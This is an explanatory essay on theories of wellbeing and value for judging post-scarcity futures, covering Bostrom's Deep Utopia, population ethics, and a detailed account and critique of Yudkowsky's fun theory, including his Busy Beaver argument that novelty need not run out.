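# Theories of value for judging futures of abundance and radical change

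## What a theory of value must do once scarcity ends

A theory of value is an account of what makes outcomes good or bad and how to compare them. Philosophers have mostly developed such theories with a world in mind where people need food and shelter, work for much of their adulthood and have little control over what they want. Several writers now ask how well these theories would work in a civilisation whose technology supplies goods at almost no cost, does every useful task better than people can, and lets people redesign their own minds.

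Theories of value that lead to much the same advice today would lead to very different advice in a civilisation without scarcity. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes this point about wellbeing, or how well a life goes for whoever lives it. A donor can send a poor family money or pay for schooling without first settling what a good life consists in, because the family can turn the help into pleasure, into whatever they most want, or into knowledge and time with friends. People who could design new kinds of mind could not leave the question open in this way, because they would need to know what makes a life good to decide which minds to make.

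### Three theories of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person. Money doesn't qualify, because people want it for what it buys. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work for this division.

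Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its conscious experiences are pleasant, and badly to the extent that they are unpleasant. Pleasure here includes enjoying a good meal, being absorbed in a proof, and feeling joy at a friend's recovery. Hedonists can also value health, justice and money, but only for the experiences they produce. On this view, two lives that feel exactly alike from the inside are equally good for the people living them, even if one person has real friends and the other only believes she does.

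Preference theorists (often called desire theorists) hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A novelist who wants readers to enjoy her books after her death gets what she wants if they do, though she will never know it. Some preference theorists count every want a person has, while others count only those about her own life.

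Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty, and most lists also include happiness. Defenders can explain why it might benefit someone to start caring about worthwhile things. They also have to explain why these items belong on the list and others do not, and how friendship benefits a hermit who is indifferent to it.

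Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons why the three families agree so widely about present-day choices. First, most help takes the form of instrumentally useful goods such as money, education and health. Second, the objective goods that people say they want, such as friendship, usually improve their experiences too. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest, more tentatively, that theories of wellbeing become popular by fitting intuitions about practical cases. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about cases that nobody had in mind when choosing among the theories.

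Once engineers can design minds, these goods need no longer occur together. Future beings might live in bliss without knowledge, friendship or beauty, or have all their preferences met while feeling very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which experience bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist may think this future has lost almost everything of value. A hedonist may see the opposite future, full of striving, understanding and love, as an enormous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines.

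### Post-scarcity, the post-instrumental condition and plasticity

Much of the vocabulary for such futures comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would be left to live for if advanced AI went well. Alexander's *Book Review* of that work contrasts deep utopias with older, "shallow" ones, whose inhabitants still face scarcity and illness but have free, high-quality health care and a government that shares goods fairly. In a deep utopia, someone who wants a five-hundred-storey palace need only whisper the request to a swarm of tiny robots. That picture combines three changes, each of which removes a guide that people now use to tell better from worse.

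Post-scarcity means that material goods are so abundant that their supply no longer limits how people live. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes Bostrom's version as a world where technology does all economically valuable work at near-zero cost. People in such a world can no longer rely on need to guide them. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom observes that almost every culture has a story about a land of plenty, and that a medieval peasant who laboured from morning to dusk would have found continual feasting and rest fantasy enough. The peasant knew what would make life better because he was hungry and tired. Someone with a full fridge and free weekends needs another way to know, and Bostrom remarks that many such people struggle instead with boredom or a lack of purpose.

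Abundance has limits even on optimistic assumptions. Two billionaires cannot both own the world's largest yacht, however rich everyone becomes, and Bostrom accepts that such "positional" goods would stay scarce. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks Bostrom underrates the problem. Even if our descendants could exploit 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, the total would be finite, and a single lineage of self-copying machines whose births outpaced their deaths would grow exponentially until it reached the limit. Schwitzgebel therefore expects competition for resources to return, though perhaps in cooperative forms. His argument depends on a guess that futures without reproductive competition would be unstable, and a sufficiently powerful government might be able to keep them stable. But resources would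 still be finite, so even if nobody lacked anything, the matter and energy that supported one kind of mind could not also support another.

Bostrom's "post-instrumental condition" is a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. This goes further than the end of paid work, since a person without a job can still exercise to stay healthy and study to learn. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's examples of technologies that might remove those reasons too, with nanobots that condition the body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing that installs new skills without study. Parenting is a harder case. As Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, if an AI nanny would raise a child better than its parents could, whatever the parents insist on doing themselves does the child some harm.

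In these cases, activities lose their usefulness. People can usually justify spending time on an activity by pointing to its results, and Davis reports that Bostrom finds a large instrumental component in many pursuits that people value for their own sake. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together and gives it a shape. The idea is older than his book. In *The Utopia of Games*, Danaher (2018) places Bernard Suits's dialogue *The Grasshopper* in a "post-instrumentalist" future of technological abundance, where Suits could argue that playing games is the highest ideal of human existence. Bostrom thinks several kinds of purpose could survive.

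Plasticity is the ability to reshape bodies, minds and desires at will. Bostrom approaches it by small steps in an interview for the podcast The Creative Process. He starts with changes that are easy to want, since most people with a bad knee would want to fix it and a short-sighted person would like to have perfect eyesight instantly. Someone who kept going in this direction might eventually become "some sort of idealized ethereal being", and Bostrom is unsure whether that being would be human and whether anyone should hurry to become it.

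Today a friend who wants to help you can take most of your wants as given and look for ways to meet them. In a plastic world, where people can edit their desires, every unmet want can be resolved by changing either the world or the want. A man who longs to compose music but has no talent for it could acquire the talent or delete the longing. Either choice would leave him with no frustrated desire, and the desires he ends up with might approve of it. An instruction to give people what they want does not settle which choice is better unless it also specifies which wants count, and when.

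These changes need not arrive together. A society could have free food and housing, for example, long before anyone could rewrite desires. Bostrom treats the changes roughly as stages, and The Independent places his post-instrumental world beyond the post-scarcity and post-work ones.

### What a full theory has to settle

A theory that can rank whole futures has to cover who counts, what is good for them, how to add up the goods and bads, and how to judge a change in values. A theory of wellbeing covers only what is good for them.

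The choice of who counts already affects how we judge the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms every year, and think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who leaves animals out will see the last few centuries simply as progress. In the future, digital beings may vastly outnumber biological ones, and society could give them too little protection or too much power. If the law lets owners use them like any other software, they may live far worse lives than they could have had. If they receive full voting rights, their faster-growing population may soon control most of society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Theories also differ on whether anything besides wellbeing counts. Welfarists hold that nothing else does, but an environmentalist who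 would like most of the reachable universe to remain an eternal nature preserve evidently disagrees.

Hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists already disagree about what is good for a being, and unfamiliar minds broaden the question. Friendship appears on most objective lists because of its role in human lives. It is much less clear whether friendship would be good for a naturally solitary mind, or what the word would mean among a thousand copies of one person who share their memories.

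Adding up wellbeing across lives raises problems, many of which philosophers study as population ethics. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of *w*, the wellbeing in each life. A critical-level view sums *w* − *c* instead, where *c* is a positive threshold, so a life below the threshold lowers the total even if it is worth living. Suppose one future has ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion people at 2 each. On the total view, the larger population is better, by two trillion units to one trillion. With a threshold of 5, the smaller population scores 950 billion and the larger one scores minus three trillion. Variable-value views combine the total with the average, and the result depends on how much weight each receives.

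Besides population size, a theorist must decide how to weigh happiness against suffering. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) offers a personal estimate from draft work that bads such as suffering deserve something like four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. Other theorists care about patterns across lives. If diversity matters in itself, a future of near-identical lives could lose almost all its value even though each life is superb. If equality matters, a future that mixes short natural lives with immensely long enhanced ones has a flaw that total wellbeing doesn't capture. Such choices do much to determine whether a view is "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best one, or "easygoing", meaning that many do.

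The remaining question is how to judge a change in values, and it is probably the least familiar. People in the far future are unlikely to value what people value now, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways for this to go badly. Society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and so miss everything that longer reflection would have taught it. Or values might drift away from anything human until they are worthless. People living through a change can find it hard to tell growth from drift. Bostrom, in the Clearer Thinking interview, imagines a generation that grows up with AI companions and prefers them to human company. Many older people would see a loss, while the young might see only their elders' hang-ups. Bostrom admits that it is very difficult to form an opinion that reflects more than one's own upbringing. The change is for the worse by the old values and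 harmless or good by the new ones, so a theorist has to say which standard applies. The candidates include the values held before the change, those held after it, those that people would reach if they knew more and had thought for longer, and a standard independent of what anyone wants.

### Human content and human standpoint

Critics sometimes object that a theory of value is too human to guide judgements about a radically different future. They may mean that the theory has human content, in that its list of goods consists of things humans happen to enjoy. Or they may mean that it has a human standpoint, in that it ranks futures by human values, even if those values approve of things no human would enjoy.

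An example separates human content from a human standpoint. Suppose a woman learns of an alien that spends its centuries in slow chemical exchange with the rock around it. She would find such a life unbearable, but she also learns that it is going very well by the alien's own standards. She is glad of that, and would think the universe worse if someone replaced the alien with a colony of cheerful humans. What she values has no human content, because nothing about the alien's life appeals to human tastes. The standpoint is still human, because she is the one who values it and her concern for strangers is a human value. Bostrom describes the same structure, for another purpose, when he imagines a person A who simply prefers that B's preferences be satisfied, which doesn't require A to share any of B's tastes.

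In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson objects mainly to the content of *Deep Utopia*. He says Bostrom asks what creatures very much like himself might enjoy, and that other humans, past and present, would find much less in the book. The book contains little, for instance, about honour or the joys of conquest or of having countless descendants. A list of goods can evidently leave out things that other humans value. Fun theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what would make life worth living for people with very advanced technology, raises similar doubts.

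A theorist can reduce human content by adding to the list or by making it more abstract. Whether she can also give up the human standpoint depends on what values are. Moral realists believe in objective facts about value that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, and a realist can try to rank futures by those facts. She might even put friendship on her list and claim that it is good for any being, in which case her theory has human content but, by her account, no human standpoint. Antirealists deny that there are such facts. MacAskill, who often writes in realist terms, suggests that an antirealist can usually replace the idea of the correct moral view with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". On that reading, a ranking of futures always comes from somebody's standpoint, and it remains open whose it should be and how much reflection should come first.

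### Four test futures

Bostrom justifies his interest in extreme cases by comparing them to "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" (quoted in Hammerton) that would expose the basic components of our values. Ordinary lives mix pleasure, satisfied wants and achievement so thoroughly that it is hard to tell which of them makes a life good. Four imagined futures separate them. Each future is stable, and nobody in it is in pain.

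Moorhouse and MacAskill call the free society "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion people at any time, who are all wonderfully happy and can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Many people asked to picture utopia would describe something close to this, a society like the present one but without its worst faults and with plenty of what people already want.

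The bliss minds have nothing but constant pleasure. They know nothing about the world, have no companions or projects, and never change. Bostrom and Alexander both warn against judging them by the image that easily comes to mind, an addict in a squalid room. The bliss minds' pleasure never fades or damages them, and it can be as deep as any a mind could feel.

The contented minds live in the third future, and their makers built them to want only what they already have. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that people will engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Suppose each contented mind has a small room and repeats a simple task every day. It feels little that is pleasant or unpleasant. It has no unmet wish, and it would sincerely decline a larger life if someone offered it one.

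The strange minds have rich, intense experiences with no human counterpart. They work for centuries on ambitious projects that matter greatly to them and sometimes fail, and they form ties with one another that are neither friendship nor love. A human visitor could understand a full explanation of these lives, but she wouldn't enjoy them or see their appeal. The strange minds would be just as puzzled by a string quartet.

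## What fun theory says makes a transformed life good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, began developing fun theory in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), where he asked how much fun the universe contains, how the amount available depends on a mind's intelligence, what emotional make-up a mind needs to enjoy it, and whether eternal life would be boring. He returned to these questions in a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009, now hosted on the online forum LessWrong and listed in *The Fun Theory Sequence*. Near the end of the series he condensed his advice into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a set of rules for novelists and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live.

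LessWrong's *Fun Theory* uses "fun" broadly, including love, learning, challenge and beauty, along with pleasure, among the things people need for a fulfilled life. Fun theory therefore looks much like an objective-list theory of wellbeing, but Yudkowsky grounds the list in what people would want for themselves and others after reflection.

### Why written utopias put readers off

In a passage quoted on LessWrong, George Orwell complained that Christian writers had never managed to describe a heaven "in which the ordinary human being actively wanted to be". He thought secular writers did little better. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky quotes Orwell's remark that the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, like the people of other utopias, are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss".

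Some bioethicists turned a similar worry into an argument against changing the human condition at all. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that much longer lives would lose their interest and seriousness. The philosopher Bernard Williams had earlier argued that an immortal would eventually find life tedious. Yudkowsky thought such arguments would persuade people until someone could describe a long, easy life worth having, so he wanted a counterexample as well as criticism of the reasoning.

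Yudkowsky thinks utopian writers focus on how utopia sounds at first rather than on what living there would be like. In *31 Laws of Fun* he grants that a heaven without work, like the land of plenty that Bostrom describes, would sound wonderful to a tired peasant, but adds that it might be much less fun two months later. He therefore tells authors to picture a typical day in the life of someone who has had time to adapt. He also warns them against filling utopia with things that people feel they ought to enjoy. Few people would choose to sing hymns forever, for example, but a believer may find that hard to admit.

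### The laws and the reasons for them

Several laws concern challenge. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky imagines a future where machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. The games take effort, so programmers write software that plays the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy, and taken to the extreme, this leaves a player staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that futurists should hope to replace low-quality work with high-quality work, not to get rid of work.

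Yudkowsky accepts that success is sometimes better than struggle. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should accept one from an alien for thirty dollars, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of the research. But the search ends once a cure is found, so it cannot occupy a civilisation for a million years. For the long run, Yudkowsky looks for activities that are good to pursue and not only good to complete. He wants them to involve real effort, a real chance of failure and somebody who experiences them. In a race, for example, it matters that the other runners exist, that the runner might lose, that her own skill and will carry her round the track, and that she feels it happen.

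Novelty matters because learning is fun and people can learn a lesson only once. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can edit his own desires. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He could see himself carving one table leg if he had something to learn from it, but Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from earlier ones. What counts as new is subtle. A summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted on LessWrong points out that people want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the shade of its pixels changes, but do not want to get bored with breathing.

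People also get used to good things. A new sports car delights its owner for only a month or so. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, and people who could redesign their minds might be tempted to remove it. Yudkowsky is wary of this because it could also damage the capacity for boredom that drives people to look for something new. He prefers to keep the treadmill and have lives improve fast enough to outrun it. The *31 Laws of Fun* call for each person's life to keep getting better, with improvements that she looks forward to but cannot predict in detail, so that they come as pleasant surprises. Her intelligence should also grow fast enough to make sense of her accumulated experience, but not so fast that she cannot absorb the change.

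Another law is that a world should fully engage people's senses, bodies and brains. A windowless office does this badly, and worse than the savanna where our ancestors lived.

Yudkowsky's laws about living by one's own strength start from a comparison with our hunter-gatherer ancestors, who wove their own baskets, strung their own bows and played flutes they had whittled themselves. In futuristic utopias, people tend to press buttons that do more and more for them by means they understand less and less. Yudkowsky advises authors to ask what the inhabitants could do for themselves, using their own bodies and brains or tools they know how to build. He thinks life in utopia should make people more formidable than we are. He even considers some gifts of knowledge harmful, because telling a person the answer takes away her chance to discover it.

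People should also choose their own paths. If a benevolent and very powerful mind arranged each person's life for the best, they would no longer need to imagine or plan their futures. Yudkowsky suggests putting the effort into choosing good initial rules, the same for everyone, and then leaving individual lives alone. He would also avoid placing humans alongside vastly superior minds, as happens in C. S. Lewis's Narnia and in Iain Banks's fictional civilisation, the Culture. Most people dislike being overshadowed, and other humans can overshadow them too. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where many people could be the best at something, but someone who competes with six billion others has almost no chance of that.

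These laws limit choice as well as protect it. An extra option can make a person worse off, because people tend to dwell on the options they didn't choose. A challenge feels less real when there is a way to bypass it, even to someone who refuses to do so. If a society constantly offers dangerously addictive pleasures, its members must never have a moment of weakness. Yudkowsky doesn't want to ban every dangerous option, since that could be overprotective. He proposes making the more dangerous options harder to reach, so that anyone able to reach them is likely to understand them.

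Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and dealing with them involves sympathy, which solving a puzzle does not. Yudkowsky therefore counts it as a loss when technology reduces people's need for one another, and he advises against artificially perfect romantic partners. Helping others is harder to preserve, because in a world without emergencies, nobody may be able to do anything for a friend that the friend could not do alone. *Singularity Fun Theory* suggests social games in which one player badly wants something she can get only with another's help. But for the help to matter, she must be unhappy without it. Yudkowsky was unsure whether people should bring unhappiness into a better world to keep this kind of kindness, and hoped someone would find a more elegant solution.

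The last group of laws concerns changes to minds. Yudkowsky considers changing brains and personalities far more fraught, both ethically and technically, than changing bodies and surroundings. He advises people to ask first what a change in the environment could achieve, and then to prefer small mental changes to large ones. Some change to pain seems hard to resist, because the pain an unskilled torturer can cause in thirty seconds outweighs the pleasure the most skilled lover can give in thirty minutes. People could make penalties proportionate, so that carelessness at a stove might still cause a blister but carelessness on the road would never put someone in a wheelchair for life. They could also abolish pain altogether. Yudkowsky says only that fiction cannot abolish it, and does not settle which option would be better in reality.

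### Whether fun would run out

Fun theory relies so heavily on novelty that it would be a problem if novelty could run out. *Complex Novelty* illustrates this worry with a Rubik's Cube. A novice who solves her first cube learns deep ideas, such as using a sequence of moves to swap a few pieces while leaving the rest in place. A second cube is less fun, and a larger cube is only slightly more fun than the second, because she already knows the ideas. Smarter minds generalise faster, so they use up a given supply of problems sooner.

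Yudkowsky replies that cleverer minds also have a larger supply of interesting problems. A chimpanzee can spend years on tasks that would bore a person in an hour, but it cannot understand a Rubik's Cube at all. He calls the problems between the trivial and the impossible for a given mind its "Fun Space". As the mind learns or grows, some problems become too easy and some impossible ones come within reach. The number of problems a mind can represent grows roughly as 2 to the power *N*, where *N* is the mind's size. Yudkowsky thinks Fun Space could grow far more slowly, at a rate like *N*², and still hold more than anyone could use before moving on to a larger mind.

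Whether a growing mind would run out of fun depends on how quickly larger minds use it up. Suppose Fun Space, the range of fun available to a mind of size *N*, grows as *N*², and the mind uses it up at a speed proportional to *N*. A mind ten times larger has a hundred times as much fun available and uses it ten times as fast, so its supply lasts ten times as long. If the speed grew as *N*³, the larger mind's supply would last only a tenth as long. Nobody knows the true rates. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky relies on the step from apes to humans, which seems to have opened up far more problems than it closed, but he admits that he lacks the mathematics to show that this would continue.

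There might also be only a limited number of deep insights. Minds that had collected them all would have only facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105 left to learn. Yudkowsky argues against this using the Busy Beaver function, which concerns Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules that depend on which of a finite number of internal states it is in. Some machines eventually halt and others run forever. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol, *n*-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape.

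The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870, and they have since proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the difficulty in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, though symmetries reduce the number that need checking. Anyone can show that a machine halts within 47 million steps by running it. Showing that a machine never halts requires a mathematical proof, and no systematic method finds one in every case.

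No finite set of axioms that proves only truths can settle every Busy Beaver number. If a program could calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*, you could find out whether an *n*-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for BB(*n*) steps. If it was still going after that, it would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether every machine halts, so no program can calculate every BB(*n*). But if a finite set of axioms proved only truths and settled every value, a program could calculate every BB(*n*) by going through the proofs until it reached one for the value it wanted. Mathematicians who want to settle more values therefore need a principle that the old axioms do not contain, and the new axioms will also leave some values unsettled.

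Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an endless series of insights, none of which anyone could derive from the others or from a general summary. He calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive, and it has several gaps. New principles need not be deep or beautiful, and the proof for some enormous machine might consist of a million dull cases. The series is endless only for minds with unlimited time and memory, which our universe may not allow. People might also enjoy the insights less if others had already found them. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* could not see why solving the next irrelevant mathematical problem would be better than carving the next table leg.

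Yudkowsky accepts that few people would want to study Turing machines until the end of time. His earlier *Singularity Fun Theory* suggests a way to connect novelty with enjoyment. Human drives such as hunger give pleasure at many stages, from the smell of a meal to the last mouthful, but the range of possible meals eventually runs out. Future people could attach similar drives to problems that never run out, with rewards for each part of a solution as well as for the whole. This requires editing desires, as Peer did, but Yudkowsky distinguishes the two cases because Peer's task repeats itself and the new problems would not. He concedes that a passion for puzzles in place of food would still be arbitrary, and that his argument is "rather shaky" because it assumes that part of the human mind's design will survive indefinitely.

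These concessions do not defeat his aim, which was only to show that at least one acceptable kind of fun need not run out. That would be enough to answer someone who thinks a very long life must be boring. A theorem about Turing machines can't show whether people would enjoy such a life, because that depends on their emotions.

### Complex and fragile value

The laws rest on a claim that value is complex. People care about many things for their own sakes, and no single one can stand in for the rest. LessWrong describes it as a common mistake to recommend that a future society maximise only one human value, such as happiness. The long list of laws is partly an argument for this claim. Someone who tries to explain what would be wrong with an endless holiday soon ends up talking about effort, surprise, other people and the truth, and none of these seems to be just a form of another.

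Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile. If people gave a very powerful AI all but one of the things they care about as its goals, the future might lose nearly all its value. His main example is boredom. An AI without it might search for the best possible experience and then replay it forever. If the designers kept boredom but left out the requirement that feelings correspond to something real, minds might feel they had made a great discovery or helped a friend when they had done neither. If the designers left out conscious experience, machines might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Each of these futures lacks something Yudkowsky wanted for the runner in her race.

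An intelligent agent that never explores will miss better options, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that other kinds of mind could explore efficiently without getting bored. An agent that moves to a new city and wants good dinners could try restaurants until further search is no longer worth the trouble, then eat at the best one every night. A person who knew her favourite restaurant would still want to try others, because she values a steady supply of new things for its own sake. Evolution may have given humans this taste because exploring was useful.

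This is a good reason to doubt that every powerful mind would have human-like boredom, but it doesn't show that a future without boredom would be worth little. A hedonist could accept the prediction and still welcome the endlessly repeated experience if it were pleasant enough. The prediction also assumes that one set of goals shapes everything, and a future in which many agents pursued different goals might keep more variety.

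### How far minds may change

Several laws in *31 Laws of Fun* allow for human beings to change. The law about engaged senses offers an alternative to the savanna, a future where "brains and bodies have changed" to suit different complicated challenges and environments. The law about superior minds would let people alter their emotions so that being unnecessary no longer bothers them. In both cases Yudkowsky adds that writers should choose the more human option in fiction for present-day readers, so some of the theory's apparent limits on the future are advice about storytelling.

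In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky writes that life would be no less meaningful for someone who was never afraid of snakes. He would also let minds that can observe their own lowest-level workings choose not to be bored by them. According to LessWrong, people might also remove values they regret having, such as bloodlust. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky distinguishes human nature, which is what we are, from "humane nature", which is what we, being human, wish we were. Only humane nature justifies keeping anything, and it is close to extrapolated volition.

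In *Artificial Fun*, Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy (2016) extend the question from improved humans to every possible mind. They represent each mind *x* and each piece of information *y* by a string of symbols, and define a function fun(*x*, *y*). It is true if *x* can efficiently turn *y* into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun"), enjoys working it out ("process fun"), or both. Otherwise it is false. Most people have neither kind of fun when they wash the dishes, but a biologist who spots a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler could have only process fun when he found a different proof that there are infinitely many primes, because he already knew the result from Euclid.

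The function is like an endless table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. A mind has infinite fun available if its row contains "true" infinitely often. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cannot prove that any row does, and they think some human rows almost certainly do not. But they are optimistic about enhanced humans, who could find old challenges trivial and still enjoy new information. Their formula seems too broad here because it counts all new knowledge as fun, though they note that people find many novelties boring.

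The table also allows for a mind that never has fun and a mind that has fun whatever it does. Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention the philosopher David Pearce's prediction that technology will make boredom impossible, in which case even uninterrupted dishwashing could be continuous fun. By their count, a mind that enjoys everything has at least as much fun available as any other. Yudkowsky would not count most of that fun, because he asks which kinds people would approve of on reflection, and this can't be settled by counting what each mind happens to enjoy.

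### Fun theory and the four test futures

The free society does well because its people are happy, they choose how to live, and scientific discoveries continue. Yudkowsky would want to know who makes those discoveries. If AI systems do all the research and bargaining while people enjoy the results, those people have lost the chance to live by their own strength. He would also be suspicious of how comfortable this future sounds. In *31 Laws of Fun* he imagines Benjamin Franklin visiting the present and finding some parts of it delightful and others horrifying, including some that are improvements. A much better future ought to shock us in the same way, at least at first.

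The bliss minds fail almost every test because they face no challenge, learn nothing and know nobody. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky objects simply that he, as a human being, does not wish to become a happy blob, and he declines to work out how much of a brain could be removed while leaving its pleasure intact.

The contented minds resemble Peer, but their lives are worse in some ways. Peer has written hundreds of comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. He finds his current work on table legs engrossing, and he will eventually move on to something else. The contented minds repeat one simple task forever and feel very little. Their satisfaction would not change Yudkowsky's verdict, because he regards the edited desire as part of the problem.

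Yudkowsky has said that he would welcome a galaxy of beings who pursue pleasures he cannot begin to empathise with, and that he expects something like this if things go well. He would probably approve of the strange minds, because they have intense experiences, care about one another in their own way, and can fail at projects that matter to them. He would not mind that a human visitor would hate to join in. He would care more about whether their centuries of work kept teaching them anything, because a project that no human could understand might still be as repetitive for the mind doing it as carving table legs.

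## Does fun theory merely preserve human tastes?

Critics of fun theory often suspect that Yudkowsky has mistaken what people like himself enjoy for what would make any future good. Some object that the things the theory lists as good, such as puzzles, pleasant surprises and close communities, reflect human tastes. Others object to judging the future by human values, as Yudkowsky openly does. Answering one objection may not answer the other. Most of these arguments come from forum posts and comments whose writers rarely developed them at length, so readers can judge them only by their reasoning.

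### Savannas, small bands and romance

Several laws of fun, including those on savanna-like surroundings, small bands and artificially perfect lovers, seem made for creatures with our evolutionary past. A software mind that had never cared about sex or status would have little use for them.

Yudkowsky can reply that he was partly advising novelists, whose readers are human, and that his laws on engaged senses and superior minds allow for people with altered brains or emotions. This answers the objection about the savanna. But the laws on small bands and romance in *31 Laws of Fun* make no such exception, so they need a different defence.

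His reasons for these laws apply more widely than the laws themselves. A small band gave its members some real control over its politics as well as the chance to be the best at something, and the warning about perfect lovers is meant to keep relationships from becoming too simple. A mind with no interest in rank would not need a band of fifty, but it might still want demanding relationships and some influence over its society. If the laws are only these reasons applied to humans, a different kind of creature could derive different laws from the same reasons.

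A more damaging version of the objection is that the list doesn't even suit most humans. The first comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, by someone others call Robin, asks whether Yudkowsky has described only "the Eliezer concept of boring". The commenter says plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, as long as they keep getting money and status. When they want a new car, they want it for the status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Another commenter contrasts people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who always need the newest *Final Fantasy*. The second group will use far more energy if its games have to grow more complex forever, so the commenter suggests splitting the resources equally and letting the first group enjoy its half for longer.

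Somebody replied to Robin that these contented winners probably have more new experiences than it seems, and would find real video-game repetition unbearable. That is plausible, but it shows only that they want some variety. Yudkowsky asks for more, because he ties novelty to learning new insights. The objection therefore challenges a central part of the theory's human content. Yudkowsky could answer it by letting people bowl for as long as they like, but then learning would be one good among several, and a life could go well without much of it.

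Yudkowsky tries to loosen his readers' attachment to their own tastes. He tells authors to look for a better world that fits none of their existing ideals, and says that if those ideals start to change, they are doing it right. When he adds that Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by some of our improvements, a commenter asks how we know they are improvements, and whether Franklin might be right. Another answers that most of what would shock him is either really bad, like nuclear bombs, or follows from lifting taboos that stood in the way of values he already held. A third replies that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their values. Even someone open to change still judges from a human standpoint, because someone has to decide which changes are for the better.

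### Deleting boredom

Yudkowsky advises people to change their surroundings before their minds. Someone who can edit her own brain may think this is backwards. Instead of spending centuries designing new challenges to avoid boredom, she could delete boredom and be happy with what she has. Much of fun theory would then look like an elaborate way to manage a feeling she could remove.

Yudkowsky's caution gives her a reason to wait. He says in *In Praise of Boredom* that nobody knows how our other values would shift if we eliminated a single emotion. He warns elsewhere that people who speculate about altered minds are going beyond what they can imagine. This is good advice for a civilisation new to editing minds, but it would carry less weight in one that had done so safely for a thousand years, so it can't show that boredom is worth keeping permanently.

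*Against Against Boredom*, a LessWrong post that responds to another called *Utopic Nightmares*, offers a more lasting reason. Suppose an agent's pleasure at each moment is Δ*U* + *c*, where Δ*U* is the change in how well it is doing and *c* is a constant. Once the agent can improve no further, Δ*U* is zero, so it feels endless bliss if *c* is positive and suffers from boredom if *c* is negative. The post suggests that humans have a strongly negative *c*, and that boredom makes us willing to accept a temporary setback on the way to something better. Removing boredom would protect a person's feelings but harm her well-being. The post recommends keeping our capacity for boredom and filling the world with interesting things so that we don't get bored, just as one can prevent pain by preventing injuries.

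Whether boredom motivates an agent to improve its life depends on how the agent makes choices. Over *T* moments, the agent's total pleasure is the total improvement in *U* plus *cT*. An agent that compares whole futures of the same length adds *cT* to every one of them, so *c* doesn't affect which one it picks. It could raise *c*, feel more pleasure, and keep improving its life as before. A simpler agent, which stays where it is until it feels bad, would need a negative *c* to make it move. Humans are probably somewhere between the two, and people who could redesign minds could make themselves more like the agent that plans ahead.

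This suggests that someone could give up the misery of boredom and still look for new things. Yudkowsky might not mind, because he isn't defending human boredom exactly as it is. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it becomes able to watch its own code run. It then sees itself sorting the same lists and calling the same routines in every game, and all its games seem alike. Yudkowsky would let such a mind exempt its basic workings from boredom, as people already exempt breathing. He says he cares mainly about how boredom should work in the long run, and doubts that our present emotions work that way.

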